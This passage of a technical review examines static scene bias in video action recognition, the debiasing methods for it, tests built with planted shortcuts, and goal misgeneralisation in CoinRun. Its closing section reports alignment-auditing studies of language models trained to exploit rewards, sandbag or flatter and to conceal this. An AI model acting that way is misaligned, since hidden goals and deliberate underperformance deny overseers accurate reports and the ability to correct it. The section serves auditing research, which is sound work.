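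*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) found the loss earlier, inside the video encoder InternVideo2. The encoder's middle layers encoded the direction of time, but after it was trained to align with language, this information faded in the later layers. A version with 6 billion parameters encoded direction better, but its accuracy still fell towards chance by the last layers. A language model that receives the output of those layers gets little evidence about direction, so it can't be ignoring that evidence. These findings don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues, who used a different encoder and tested speed.

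Some temporal information may be missing from the encoders. In *The Time Machine*, Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara (2026) trained a model called TIME only on the paths of moving points in simulated collisions between simple objects. Adding its features to those of V-JEPA 2 improved results on Something-Something and Diving48, and by up to 18% on some fine-grained activities. TIME received no pixels from real video, so the gain is unlikely to come from appearance. Either V-JEPA 2 did not encode this movement, or it encoded it in a form that the classifier on top could not use.

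*Time Blindness* (2025) reports a more extreme failure, on videos whose content is visible only through changes between frames. People identified the content more than 95% of the time at 20 to 30 frames per second, but never at one frame per second. The video-language models of the time scored 0% at every speed, even after training on up to 1,100 such videos. The study concludes that the models' architecture can't extract this kind of information.

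That may be right for those models, but not for video networks in general, since the 3D networks that Ilic and colleagues trained on moving noise learned to recognise many actions. A model could also have partial ability and still score zero, because it gets no credit for detecting that something moved if it can't name it. Probing the encoders on the same videos would show whether their features contain any information about the movement. If they don't, a method like SPOD has nothing to recover.

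## Training models to ignore static cues

Adjusting an encoder's activity after training cannot recover a movement the encoder never learned to represent, so the training itself has to change. Debiasing changes the training so that a model relies less on static cues. To test such a change, researchers train one copy of a network as usual and another with the change, then compare their scores on several tests. If the change made the network less dependent on the background, accuracy should rise both on SCUBA (people moving in front of unrelated still images) and on ARAS (filmed actions in rare places). If only one rises, the change may have had a narrower effect.

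### Penalising features that reveal the scene

Choi and colleagues add two terms to the usual training. For one of them, they train a second classifier to name the type of place from the action network's features. Kinetics has no scene labels, so a network trained on photographs of places supplies them. On an ordinary clip, the action network minimises

action penalty − 0.5 × scene penalty

where both are cross-entropy penalties. The scene classifier learns to make the scene penalty small, while the minus sign pushes the features to make it large. Features that distinguish a baseball field from a stage therefore cost the network something, even when they help it name the action.

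The other term uses copies of the clips with a plain rectangle over every person. On these, the network maximises the entropy of its action probabilities p:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when it gives every action the same probability, so the network learns not to answer confidently when nobody is visible.

Choi and colleagues trained a small 3D network, 3D-ResNet-18, on a 200-class subset of Kinetics. Debiasing lowered the scene classifier's accuracy from 29.7% to 2.9%, where guessing would give 0.3%. When they fine-tuned the network on other datasets, debiasing raised accuracy from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB51, from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF101, and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. Most of the gain on HMDB51 came from the scene term, which raised accuracy to 56.2% by itself.

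They also found larger gains on datasets with less scene bias, as one would expect if the network had learned more about the action. But they divided each gain by the original accuracy, so 2.5 points on Diving48 became 14% and one point on UCF101 became 1%. If the gain is instead measured as the share of errors removed, it is smallest on Diving48 (3%, compared with 6% on UCF101 and 7% on HMDB51). Because the pattern depends on the measure, it is weak evidence that the network learned more about the action.

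### A lower scene score without a better SCUBA score

Li and colleagues reimplemented this method and several others and ran them all on the same tests. The table gives their results for Swin-T on Kinetics-400, in percent. SCUFO clips are frozen copies of SCUBA clips, and contrasted accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model is right on the moving clip and wrong on the frozen one.

| Training | Ordinary | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted | ARAS |
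|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| Choi and colleagues | 72.2 | 42.3 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 60.3 |
| ActorCutMix | 74.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 61.2 |
| FAME | 73.8 | 48.8 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 60.4 |
| StillMix | 73.9 | 44.1 | 5.5 | 39.4 | 62.5 |

Choi and colleagues' method hardly changed the SCUBA score. With TSM in place of Swin-T, the score fell from 37.39% to 36.95%, and accuracy on ARAS fell by nearly 3 points. Li and colleagues ran each Kinetics experiment only once, so the small differences mean little, but the results show no sign of the improvement one might expect given the drop from 29.7% to 2.9%.

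A network can't use information that it doesn't encode, so debiasing can't have removed the scene from the features if the network still uses the scene. One of the two results must be weaker evidence than it seems.

The most obvious explanation is that the scores aren't comparable, because the scene scores come from 3D-ResNet-18 and the SCUBA scores come from other networks, which another team trained on twice as many classes. Li and colleagues don't report scene-classifier accuracy for their versions, so those versions may have kept most of the scene information. Their versions didn't reproduce the better transfer either. When they trained a linear classifier for HMDB51 on TSM's fixed features, debiasing lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 63.8%.

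Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the network that Choi and colleagues had released. It averaged 20.5% on the HMDB51 version of SCUBA and 8.9% on the UCF101 version, while TSM, starting from ImageNet weights, averaged 15.0% and 10.7%. The effect of debiasing can't be isolated from these scores because the comparison doesn't include a copy of the same network trained without debiasing.

The 2.9% is also suspect, because it seems to be the accuracy of the same classifier that the features were trained to fool. A new classifier trained on the finished features might do much better. If the features still distinguish bowling from swimming, it could predict "bowling alley" for one and "pool" for the other, and that alone would almost certainly be right more than 2.9% of the time. So the low score probably doesn't show that the scene information was gone, only that the original classifier could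 no longer use it.

Even removing all scene information from a network's features might not raise its SCUBA accuracy much. A network that ignores the conference room behind a golfer must still recognise the swing, and penalising scene features doesn't teach it to do that. Measuring both scores on the same network, with and without debiasing, and using a newly trained scene probe, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

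Kobayashi and colleagues had a similar problem with a newer method. They train an ordinary TimeSformer beside a second stream that receives little or no usable information about frame order, and penalise statistical dependence between the two sets of features. The method can also include a scene classifier like the one above. On 32 Kinetics classes for which people need the frame order, the version with the least dependence kept 73.5% of its accuracy when the people were removed from the videos. Another version kept only 66.5%, although its dependence score was more than twice as high. Some of that difference is because its two streams have the same design, but the researchers conclude that lower dependence doesn't directly mean lower static bias.

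The version that kept 66.5% also lost 7 points of ordinary accuracy. On UCF101, the same method lowered the share of accuracy kept without people in the video from 69.2% to 60.9%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The scene classifier made no difference to that share on UCF101.

### Replacing the background during training

ActorCutMix and FAME change the training videos instead of the features. Both cut the foreground out of a clip and put it on a different background, keeping the label. ActorCutMix finds the foreground with boxes around detected people, while FAME estimates it from pixel statistics, without a trained detector. A pool then appears behind many different actions, so it is no longer a reliable cue.

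FAME raised Swin-T's SCUBA accuracy on HMDB51 from 43.93% to 51.40%, a much clearer gain than the scene penalty produced. But accuracy on the frozen clips also rose, from 20.46% to 26.92%. The share of clips that the network classified correctly both moving and frozen grew from 16.1% to 21.7%, so about three quarters of the net gain was on clips that it could classify without any movement. On Kinetics-400, the proportion was about 40%.

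Li and colleagues reasonably infer that replacing the background shifts some of a network's reliance to the person's static appearance. A swimmer wears the same swimsuit against every new background, and the swimsuit becomes a relatively more useful cue once the pool is gone. The network may also have learned more about movement, since contrasted accuracy rose by 1.8 points on HMDB51 and 4.1 on Kinetics-400.

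A recent version, *Interaction-Aware Scene Debiasing for Action Recognition* (2025), pastes the person together with the objects they interact with, so a guitarist moved to a beach keeps the guitar. This makes the label fairer, but the guitar remains a static cue, so results on frozen clips matter even more for this method. For photographs, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that swapping helps even when every training image shows an object against its usual background. It also reports that some of the resulting placements are unrealistic.

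### Blending in still frames

StillMix, the method that Li and colleagues propose, doesn't need to find the person at all. It has three steps:

- Train a single-frame network to name the action from one frame.
- Collect the frames on which this network is most confident, such as a clear view of a pool.
- Blend one of these frames into every frame of a randomly chosen training clip, and keep the clip's own label.

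The blend is

new frame(t) = λ × original frame(t) + (1 − λ) × still frame

with λ close to 0.5. A ghostly pool may now lie over a clip of somebody juggling, and the correct answer is still "juggling". The same goes for a ghostly swimmer in a swimsuit, so the method acts on foreground and background cues alike.

Choosing telling frames matters less than the design suggests. For TSM with ImageNet initial weights on HMDB51, contrasted accuracy was 6.5% without debiasing, 33.1% with the most telling frames, 31.2% with random frames and 29.2% with the least telling ones. Keeping the label unchanged was essential. When the researchers mixed the two labels in the same proportion as the pictures, contrasted accuracy was only 5.1%.

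On Kinetics-400, StillMix raised Swin-T's contrasted accuracy by 13.5 points, but only 2.4 points came from getting more moving clips right, and the other 11.1 came from failing on more frozen clips. Other tests give somewhat better evidence that the network changed its behaviour on moving clips. Accuracy on ARAS rose by 2.3 points. In clips with a motionless bystander, when the choice was between the two people's actions, the network picked the moving person's 86% of the time, up from 73%.

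StillMix had much less effect on UniFormerV2, the large model built on CLIP. SCUBA accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.2%, and SCUFO accuracy fell slightly from 44.0% to 43.2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's extensive pretraining on still images, which fine-tuning can't easily undo.

Ordinary pretraining on video can also help as much as debiasing. Starting TSM from Kinetics instead of ImageNet weights raised its SCUBA accuracy on HMDB51 from 15% to 38%, while training with StillMix from ImageNet weights raised it to 37%. But Kinetics pretraining also nearly doubled SCUFO accuracy, which StillMix lowered.

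### Penalising correct answers on frozen clips

ALBAR, from Fioresi and colleagues, pairs each training clip with a frozen copy made from one of its own frames. The network minimises four terms:

action penalty on the moving clip − action penalty on the frozen clip + 4 × Σ p log p on the frozen clip + 10 × gradient size on the frozen clip

The minus sign rewards the network for giving the correct label a low probability when the clip is frozen. The third term is the negative of the entropy, so minimising it spreads the probabilities evenly across the labels. The last term measures how much the output changes when the frozen clip changes slightly, and keeps training stable.

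Fioresi and colleagues tested the terms separately on HMDB51 with Swin-T. "Bystander" is accuracy on the clips with a motionless second person.

| Terms added to ordinary training | Ordinary | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.92 | 43.93 | 20.46 | 27.84 | 36.58 |
| Penalty for correct answers | 72.61 | 42.29 | 0.00 | 42.29 | 32.77 |
| Entropy | 71.57 | 46.02 | 2.97 | 44.30 | 38.40 |
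| Penalty and entropy | 72.22 | 46.81 | 0.49 | 46.72 | 41.13 |
| Entropy and gradient | 73.86 | 49.14 | 9.74 | 41.11 | 42.89 |
| All three | 72.81 | 53.53 | 1.50 | 53.22 | 48.13 |

With the penalty alone, contrasted accuracy rose, but the network did slightly worse on every kind of moving clip. Fioresi and colleagues attribute this to the network's confident wrong answers on frozen clips.

The formula rewards a network for recognising static cues and then giving the correct class a low probability. With 51 classes, a network that learned nothing from a frozen archer would give "archery" a probability of 1/51, for a cross-entropy penalty of 3.9. To lower the probability of "archery" in particular, a network has to recognise the archer. If it lowers that probability to 0.0001, the penalty rises to 9.2. Because training subtracts this penalty, the second network does better, and it can keep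 improving without limit by lowering the probability further.

A score of exactly zero is consistent with this, because random guessing among 51 labels would get about 150 of the 7,680 frozen clips right. But it isn't proof. These clips cover only 21 of the 51 classes, so a network that gave every frozen clip the same label, from one of the other 30 classes, would also score zero without recognising anything. Training a new classifier on the network's features for frozen clips would show whether those features still identify the action.

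In the full method, the entropy term raises the loss for confident wrong answers, which removes the crudest way of satisfying the penalty. But the network can still lower its loss by recognising the correct label and ranking it last. On a frozen clip, an even spread over 51 classes gives a combined value of −19.7 for the penalty and entropy terms. Giving the correct label a probability of one in a million and spreading the rest evenly gives −29.5, a lower and therefore better value.

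The scores fit this calculation fairly well. As Fioresi and colleagues raised the entropy weight from 2 to 4 to 8, SCUFO accuracy rose from 0.00% to 0.42% to 1.86%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. On Kinetics-400, the full method scored 0.11% on frozen clips, where guessing would give 0.25%. These very low scores therefore don't show that the network has stopped encoding static cues.

The full method improved results on moving clips. SCUBA accuracy on HMDB51 rose by 9.6 points and accuracy with a bystander by 11.6. The gradient term seems to have contributed a good deal to these gains, although it helped little by itself.

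### Frozen clips and moving clips

Fioresi and colleagues argue that because a clip and its frozen copy differ only in motion, the network has to use motion to tell them apart. That much is true. But the network could use motion only to detect that something is moving, and then name the action from the guitar. Consider a network that follows this rule:

- If nothing moves, give every action the same probability.
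- If anything moves, name the action that goes with the objects and clothing.

Such a network would do well on ALBAR's frozen-clip terms and score no better than guessing on SCUFO, while still relying on appearance in every moving clip. The loss on moving clips wouldn't discourage this, because it is the ordinary action penalty, which is equally low whether the network bases its correct answer on the guitar or the strumming.

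A low score on frozen clips therefore shows how a network behaves when nothing moves, but by itself it is almost no evidence of how the network handles moving clips. In the ablation, for example, SCUFO accuracy was 0.00% with the penalty alone and 9.74% with the entropy and gradient terms, yet the second network was nearly 7 points better on SCUBA and 10 points better with a bystander.

The evidence has to come from accuracy on the moving clips instead, where the size of the effect depends on the dataset. On Kinetics-400, ALBAR raised contrasted accuracy by 19 points but raised SCUBA accuracy by only 1.8 points and ARAS accuracy by 2.2.

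The bystander clips give the best evidence that ALBAR reduces the influence of static appearance. Adding a bystander to striped clips lowered one ALBAR version's score from 50.1% to 49.8%, while the ordinary network's fell from 41.4% to 36.6%. But the bystander is frozen, so the network may have learned in training to ignore figures that don't move. The test also doesn't show whether the network still relies on the moving person's equipment and clothes.

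### When the training resembles the test

ALBAR trains on frozen clips like those in SCUFO, and FAME trains on pasted foregrounds like those in SCUBA. StillMix puts still pictures over moving videos, which is similar to how SCUBA puts a moving person in front of a still picture. In each case, some of the improvement may come from training on similar edits.

ActorCutMix may have trained Swin-T to use the background immediately around a person, such as the snow around a skier. It raised the network's SCUBA accuracy by 16.3 points on UCF101, but by only 2.9 on HMDB51 and 4.0 on Kinetics-400. Of the three, only UCF101 had test clips made from boxes with some background left in them, and ActorCutMix also relies on boxes around people.

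StillMix scored 58.2% on the clips with boxes, 10 points more than ALBAR. After Fioresi and colleagues tightened the masks, it scored 24.7%, nearly 2 points less than ALBAR. Using both methods together gave 31.2% with tight masks, so they seem to do partly different things.

The gains are small on unedited videos, which are a fairer test because none of these methods train on anything resembling a rare scene or a mime. FAME added 7 points on Kinetics SCUBA but only 0.2 on ARAS. StillMix and ALBAR each added about 2 points on ARAS, little more than the uncertainty from having only 1,038 clips, although StillMix improved three different networks by 1.3 to 2.3 points. On Something-Something V2, where appearance helps less, StillMix raised TSM's accuracy from 57.5% to 58.7%, while VideoMix, a general augmentation method that does little to reduce static bias, raised it to 58.2%.

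### Making appearance uninformative

Researchers can choose training examples in which static cues don't predict the answer, instead of penalising those cues. *V-JEPA-LM* does this for video-language models. In one exercise, the correct answer is "open" when a clip of somebody opening a drawer plays forwards and "close" when it plays backwards. Another teaches relative speed by showing two copies of a clip, one above the other, with the frames of one copy spread over a longer stretch of the action. Computers can generate such examples from any suitable collection of videos without new annotation.

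A forward clip and its reversed copy contain exactly the same frames, so no static cue can tell them apart. But a network could still distinguish a drawer opening from one closing without following the hand, by comparing the first and last frames. The same training also uses mirrored clips to teach left and right. This is a weaker control because mirroring reverses the direction a person faces as well as the direction they move, so a model could infer which way someone is walking from the way they face.

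*InstrAct* (2026) describes two related earlier approaches: a dataset that reverses actions to create difficult wrong answers, and a method that writes captions in which only the verb is wrong.

The approach works very well when the designers can change the cue freely. In a toy experiment in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a coloured blob moved in one of eight directions, and during training each direction had its own colour. When the colours changed, an ordinary network's accuracy at identifying the direction fell from 100% to 52%. A network that also trained on the same movements in other colours stayed at 100%. With real people, the equivalent would be changing a swimmer's swimsuit, build and pose while keeping the stroke, which no method described here can do.

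The choice of labels can have a similar effect. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* fine-tuned a network to tell three-point shots from free throws in basketball, with full appearance as input. Heat maps then centred on the raised arms and the release of the ball. When the task was to identify the player, the same type of network shifted towards static appearance. Heat maps can't show that the network used the movement, but a network would plausibly learn more about shooting when players in the same uniforms appear under both labels.

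### What a model loses without context

Debiasing always risks removing something useful. Zhou and colleagues' person-only network lost more than half of its ordinary accuracy, and gentler methods still tend to lose a little. Fukuzawa and colleagues found that the loss depends on how strongly a method debiases. They masked the background in different proportions of the training clips and tested ViFi-CLIP on 50 classes it hadn't trained on, using ordinary Kinetics videos and mimes of the same actions.

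| Training clips with the background masked | Kinetics-400 | Mimed actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 16.7% |
| Half | 73.6% | 17.7% |
| Two thirds | 72.4% | 19.3% |
| All | 67.6% | 18.9% |

Masking the background in two thirds of the training clips lowered performance by 2 points on ordinary videos and raised it by 2.6 on mimes. Masking the rest lowered performance on ordinary videos by almost 5 more points, with no further gain on mimes. A network that never receives a background during training can't learn when the background is helpful, and ordinary videos look unlike anything it trained on.

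ALBAR trains a network to ignore all static cues, not just the background. Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes no static information should be useful. That assumption could be dangerous in the care-home bedroom. A resident who has fallen may lie motionless on the carpet, and if the clip starts after the fall, the still picture is the only evidence of it. ALBAR trains the network to give such a clip a high-entropy prediction, which favours no action strongly. High entropy on frozen clips looks like success on a bias test, but here it could mean that the fall goes undetected and nobody comes to help.

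### Keeping action and scene apart

Another option is to keep the scene information but store it separately from the action. In the earlier example of the singer, the field favoured baseball by a thousand to one and the movement favoured singing by a hundred to one. A model that estimated the scene and movement factors separately could use both for an archive of sports videos and ignore the scene factor wherever it no longer held.

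Designing a network with one path for appearance and another for motion doesn't guarantee that it will separate the two. *SemanticMoments* (2026) points out that designers of earlier two-path networks trained both paths on the same action labels. Appearance often predicted those labels more reliably than motion did, so the networks kept relying on it.

Bae, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *DEVIAS*, give the two parts different labels. Their transformer summarises a clip in two vectors called slots. Each small block of the video divides its contribution between the slots:

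share of block n for slot k = e^M(n,k) / Σ e^M(n,i)

where M(n,k) measures how well the block matches the slot, and the sum runs over the slots. A block that gives 0.9 of its weight to one slot has only 0.1 left for the other, so the slots compete. One slot learns to predict the action and the other the scene.

Since scenes predict actions in the training data, the network could predict both sets of labels correctly and still encode the pool in the action slot. Bae and colleagues therefore add a small decoder that must predict the person's outline from the action slot. Without this decoder, accuracy on one UCF101 version of SCUBA fell from 40.1% to 31.6%.

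The table compares DEVIAS with the same type of transformer trained only on actions, and with that transformer plus FAME. HVU is a set of real videos labelled for both action and scene. Its "new pairs" are combinations of action and scene that don't occur in training. The SCUBA scores are averages over two kinds of background.

| Test | Action labels only | With FAME | DEVIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, ordinary | 92.9% | 91.6% | 90.1% |
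| UCF101, SCUBA | 16.7% | 20.2% | 39.4% |
| Kinetics-400, ordinary | 76.8% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| Kinetics-400, SCUBA | 45.6% | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| HVU, familiar pairs | 82.5% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| HVU, new pairs | 34.9% | 35.4% | 36.2% |

DEVIAS's most impressive result is on the UCF101 clips with boxes, and it may not hold up with tighter masks. On Kinetics-400, DEVIAS was barely ahead of FAME, and on real videos with new pairs of actions and scenes it gained 1.3 points over ordinary training. It could still recognize scenes. Compared with a network trained only on scenes, it named them better on HVU but somewhat worse on Kinetics-400.

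To check that the slots contain different things, Bae and colleagues stored the action slots of the UCF101 training videos and looked up the ten nearest matches for each test video. Using the test video's action slot, this gave the right action 89.7% of the time. Using its scene slot gave 4.5%, compared with 62.8% for a simpler network with two summary vectors and no competition. This shows only that the slots use different codes, though Bae and colleagues take it as proof of separation. Both slots could hold the same information in different forms, and matching between them would still fail. A classifier trained to predict the action from the scene slot would measure how much action information the slot contains. It probably contains a lot, because scenes predict actions well on UCF101.

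The action slot may also contain a lot of static information. The decoder produces a single outline averaged over the clip, so it trains the slot to encode where the person was rather than how they moved. Nothing in the design separates the swimmer's stroke from the swimsuit, and Bae and colleagues didn't test the model on frozen clips.

After fine-tuning on datasets that depend more on movement, DEVIAS reached 84.4% on Diving48 and 75.2% on Something-Something V2, against 81.5% and 74.2% for the network trained only on actions. The two networks did equally well on UCF101. These gains may be real, but a network trained only to name scenes reached 71.8% on Something-Something V2 after the same fine-tuning. If learning to name scenes prepares a network nearly as well as learning to name actions, most of the final accuracy must come from the shared pretraining and the fine-tuning. The better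 transfer that Choi and colleagues reported also came after fine-tuning, so it is also only indirect evidence of what their debiased network had learned.

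## Testing the tests on models with a known shortcut

Probes, heat maps and shifted tests can disagree about what a network has learned, and with an ordinary network nobody knows for certain which is right. To get around this, researchers can plant a shortcut by adding a cue to the training examples of one class. They then train a network on those examples and apply the verification method. Finding the cue counts as a hit, while reporting it in a network trained without it counts as a false alarm.

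A planted shortcut can look like an improvement in ordinary testing. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes adding coughs at random moments to recordings of happy speech. The network's score for detecting happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### A tag on an X-ray

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one class of each dataset, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, the hand X-rays of children before puberty all had the letters "MGH" on them.

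Planting a cue makes it available, but the network may not use it, so the researchers measured this directly:

reliance = share of images that switch to the planted class after the cue is added

They counted only images that had no cue and that the network had put in another class. The equivalent for swimming would be to add a pool to clips of other actions and count how many the network then labels "swimming". They treated networks scoring above 0.85 as relying on the cue, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every cue as normal.

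These cut-offs make hits and false alarms easy to define, but they leave out intermediate cases, which may include many natural networks. The action models that Chung and colleagues tested named the background's action in 29.5% of random swaps. That is a different measure, but it suggests a partial reliance on the background that this experiment doesn't cover.

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation:

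- Heat maps, from four methods that use gradients.
- TCAV, which measures whether a concept chosen by the user raises the score for a class. The user supplies example images, such as X-rays with tags, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images.
- Influence functions, which estimate which training images had the most effect on the network's error for a given image.

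The heat maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. The table shows how similar each method's maps are to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
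| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps from the two kinds of network looked almost equally suspicious, and with the plain gradient method, the normal networks' maps looked slightly more so. A map that highlights the tag is therefore hardly any evidence that the network uses it. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35 even when the network relied on the blur. This matters for action recognition because the lighting of an indoor pool is more like a blur than a tag.

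TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, they found no significant difference between the normal networks and those with a shortcut. Influence functions were informative only if the user chose a test image that contained the cue. One method discovers concepts automatically, so the user doesn't need to know the cue beforehand, but its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

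The researchers also compared heat maps from the two kinds of network on images without any cue, since a user may have only such images. They conclude that the maps would give no warning of the tag or the stripes, though their measurements are less clear. For the hand X-rays with the tag as the planted cue, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But two normal networks with different random starting points might differ just as much, and a user with a single network has no second set of maps for comparison.

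Saliency maps of images without the shortcut cue can help detect the shortcut if the cue always appears in the same position. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to classify images with a white square in the corner as "automobile". Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner for 100% of the test images with the square and 92% of those without it. A scene cue such as a pool has no fixed position in the frame, so maps of images without it are less likely to reveal the shortcut.

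### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then showed dog-breed classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

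| Explanation shown | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the flawed classifier. Without the warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they may have raised some doubt without leading people to reject it. The influential training images lowered the normal classifier's rating just as much.

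### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that some explanations do contain the information, even if people can't use it. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and used explanations from 70 of each to teach the classifier to distinguish the two kinds. Then they tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

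When the cue was a stripe on pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 83% of the time using heat maps, 88% using influential training images and 71% using extracted concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. On pictures from the planted class without the stripe, it was right 90%, 89% and 62% of the time, respectively. So explanations can differ consistently even for pictures without the stripe, which casts some doubt on the pessimistic conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues.

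However, the classifier learned from 70 networks with this same shortcut, an advantage no real user has. The cue was unknown only in that nobody had described it. Training the classifier on networks with one cue and testing it on networks with another would be closer to the real problem.

The classifier may also have detected something other than the shortcut. For pictures from the other classes with no stripe, even a perfect explanation should look the same for both kinds of network. Cardozo and colleagues confirmed this with simulated explanations, on which the classifier scored about 50%. But it scored 83% on the real influential images for such pictures. Training on altered images may change a network in ways that have little to do with whether it relies on the stripe.

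*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It planted five correlations in sound recordings, and the networks learned four of them as shortcuts. Its method, which looks for concepts that recur in explanations over time, clearly identified three of the four and described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for networks that had not learned a shortcut. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the method might be adaptable to video, which also unfolds over time.

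### A coin at the end of the level

Planted shortcuts can also affect agents, which are programs that choose actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

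They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The coin was at the end of every training level, so running to the right earned as much reward as seeking the coin. The end of the level is therefore a shortcut, like the pool in a set of swimming videos.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped further. As with the coloured digits, this figure may not carry over to video, and the amount of variation needed differs even between games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication of CoinRun, spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the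 cheese's usual location as a guide until it varied over quite a large area.

The success rate alone can be misleading here, because an agent can pick up the coin in passing. In another rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Scores on shifted video tests need a similar baseline, such as the accuracy of a network that averages its frames and can't use movement.

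Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a different shortcut from its actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot beside the wall. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was the wall and predicted its behaviour incorrectly. A probe of one part of an action-recognition model could be misleading in the same way.

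An agent's goal affects a whole series of actions, while a classifier gives a single answer for each input. If the agent jumps over every enemy and then runs past the coin, it can clearly still play the game after the change. If a classifier labels a singer "baseball", that one wrong answer doesn't show whether it can recognise singing. But the agent's path doesn't show whether the agent recognises the coin and ignores it, or never learned to recognise it away from the wall.

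To distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compare how probable a path is under goal-seeking policies and under arbitrary ones. In a small grid world, a path to the wrong goal had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal-seeking policies and 30 under the arbitrary ones, so goal-seeking was the far more probable explanation. For a policy that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the arbitrary policies. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, which is hard to provide for anything much more complex.

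### Searching for hidden behaviour in language models

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a language model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit its reward system and conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams discovered the objective.

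People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so later studies use language models as investigators. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early ideas. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

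Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model and had one additional tool in each condition. The table shows the three most successful tools and the one the researchers describe as harmful in all cases. A second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for each of the three successful tools.

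| Additional tool | Access needed | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Let the model continue raw text | Control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Let the model write the user's messages | Control of the input format | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's answer | Control of the input format | 51.6% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

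The best tools therefore didn't require access to the model's internals. They required more than an ordinary chat window, but researchers still call them "black-box" tools because they only involve text going in and out. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release. That may not always be enough, since auditors with such access could not identify deliberately underperforming models in another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite.

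Tools that read or change internal activity helped with some models. For the easiest group of models with weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. Accurate evidence did not always help either. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool reported features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

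These success rates measure hits much better than false alarms. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, even if the other nine were wrong. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour. Including some clean models, and letting the investigator answer "nothing", would show how often it reports a behaviour that isn't there.

### Are planted shortcuts easier to find?

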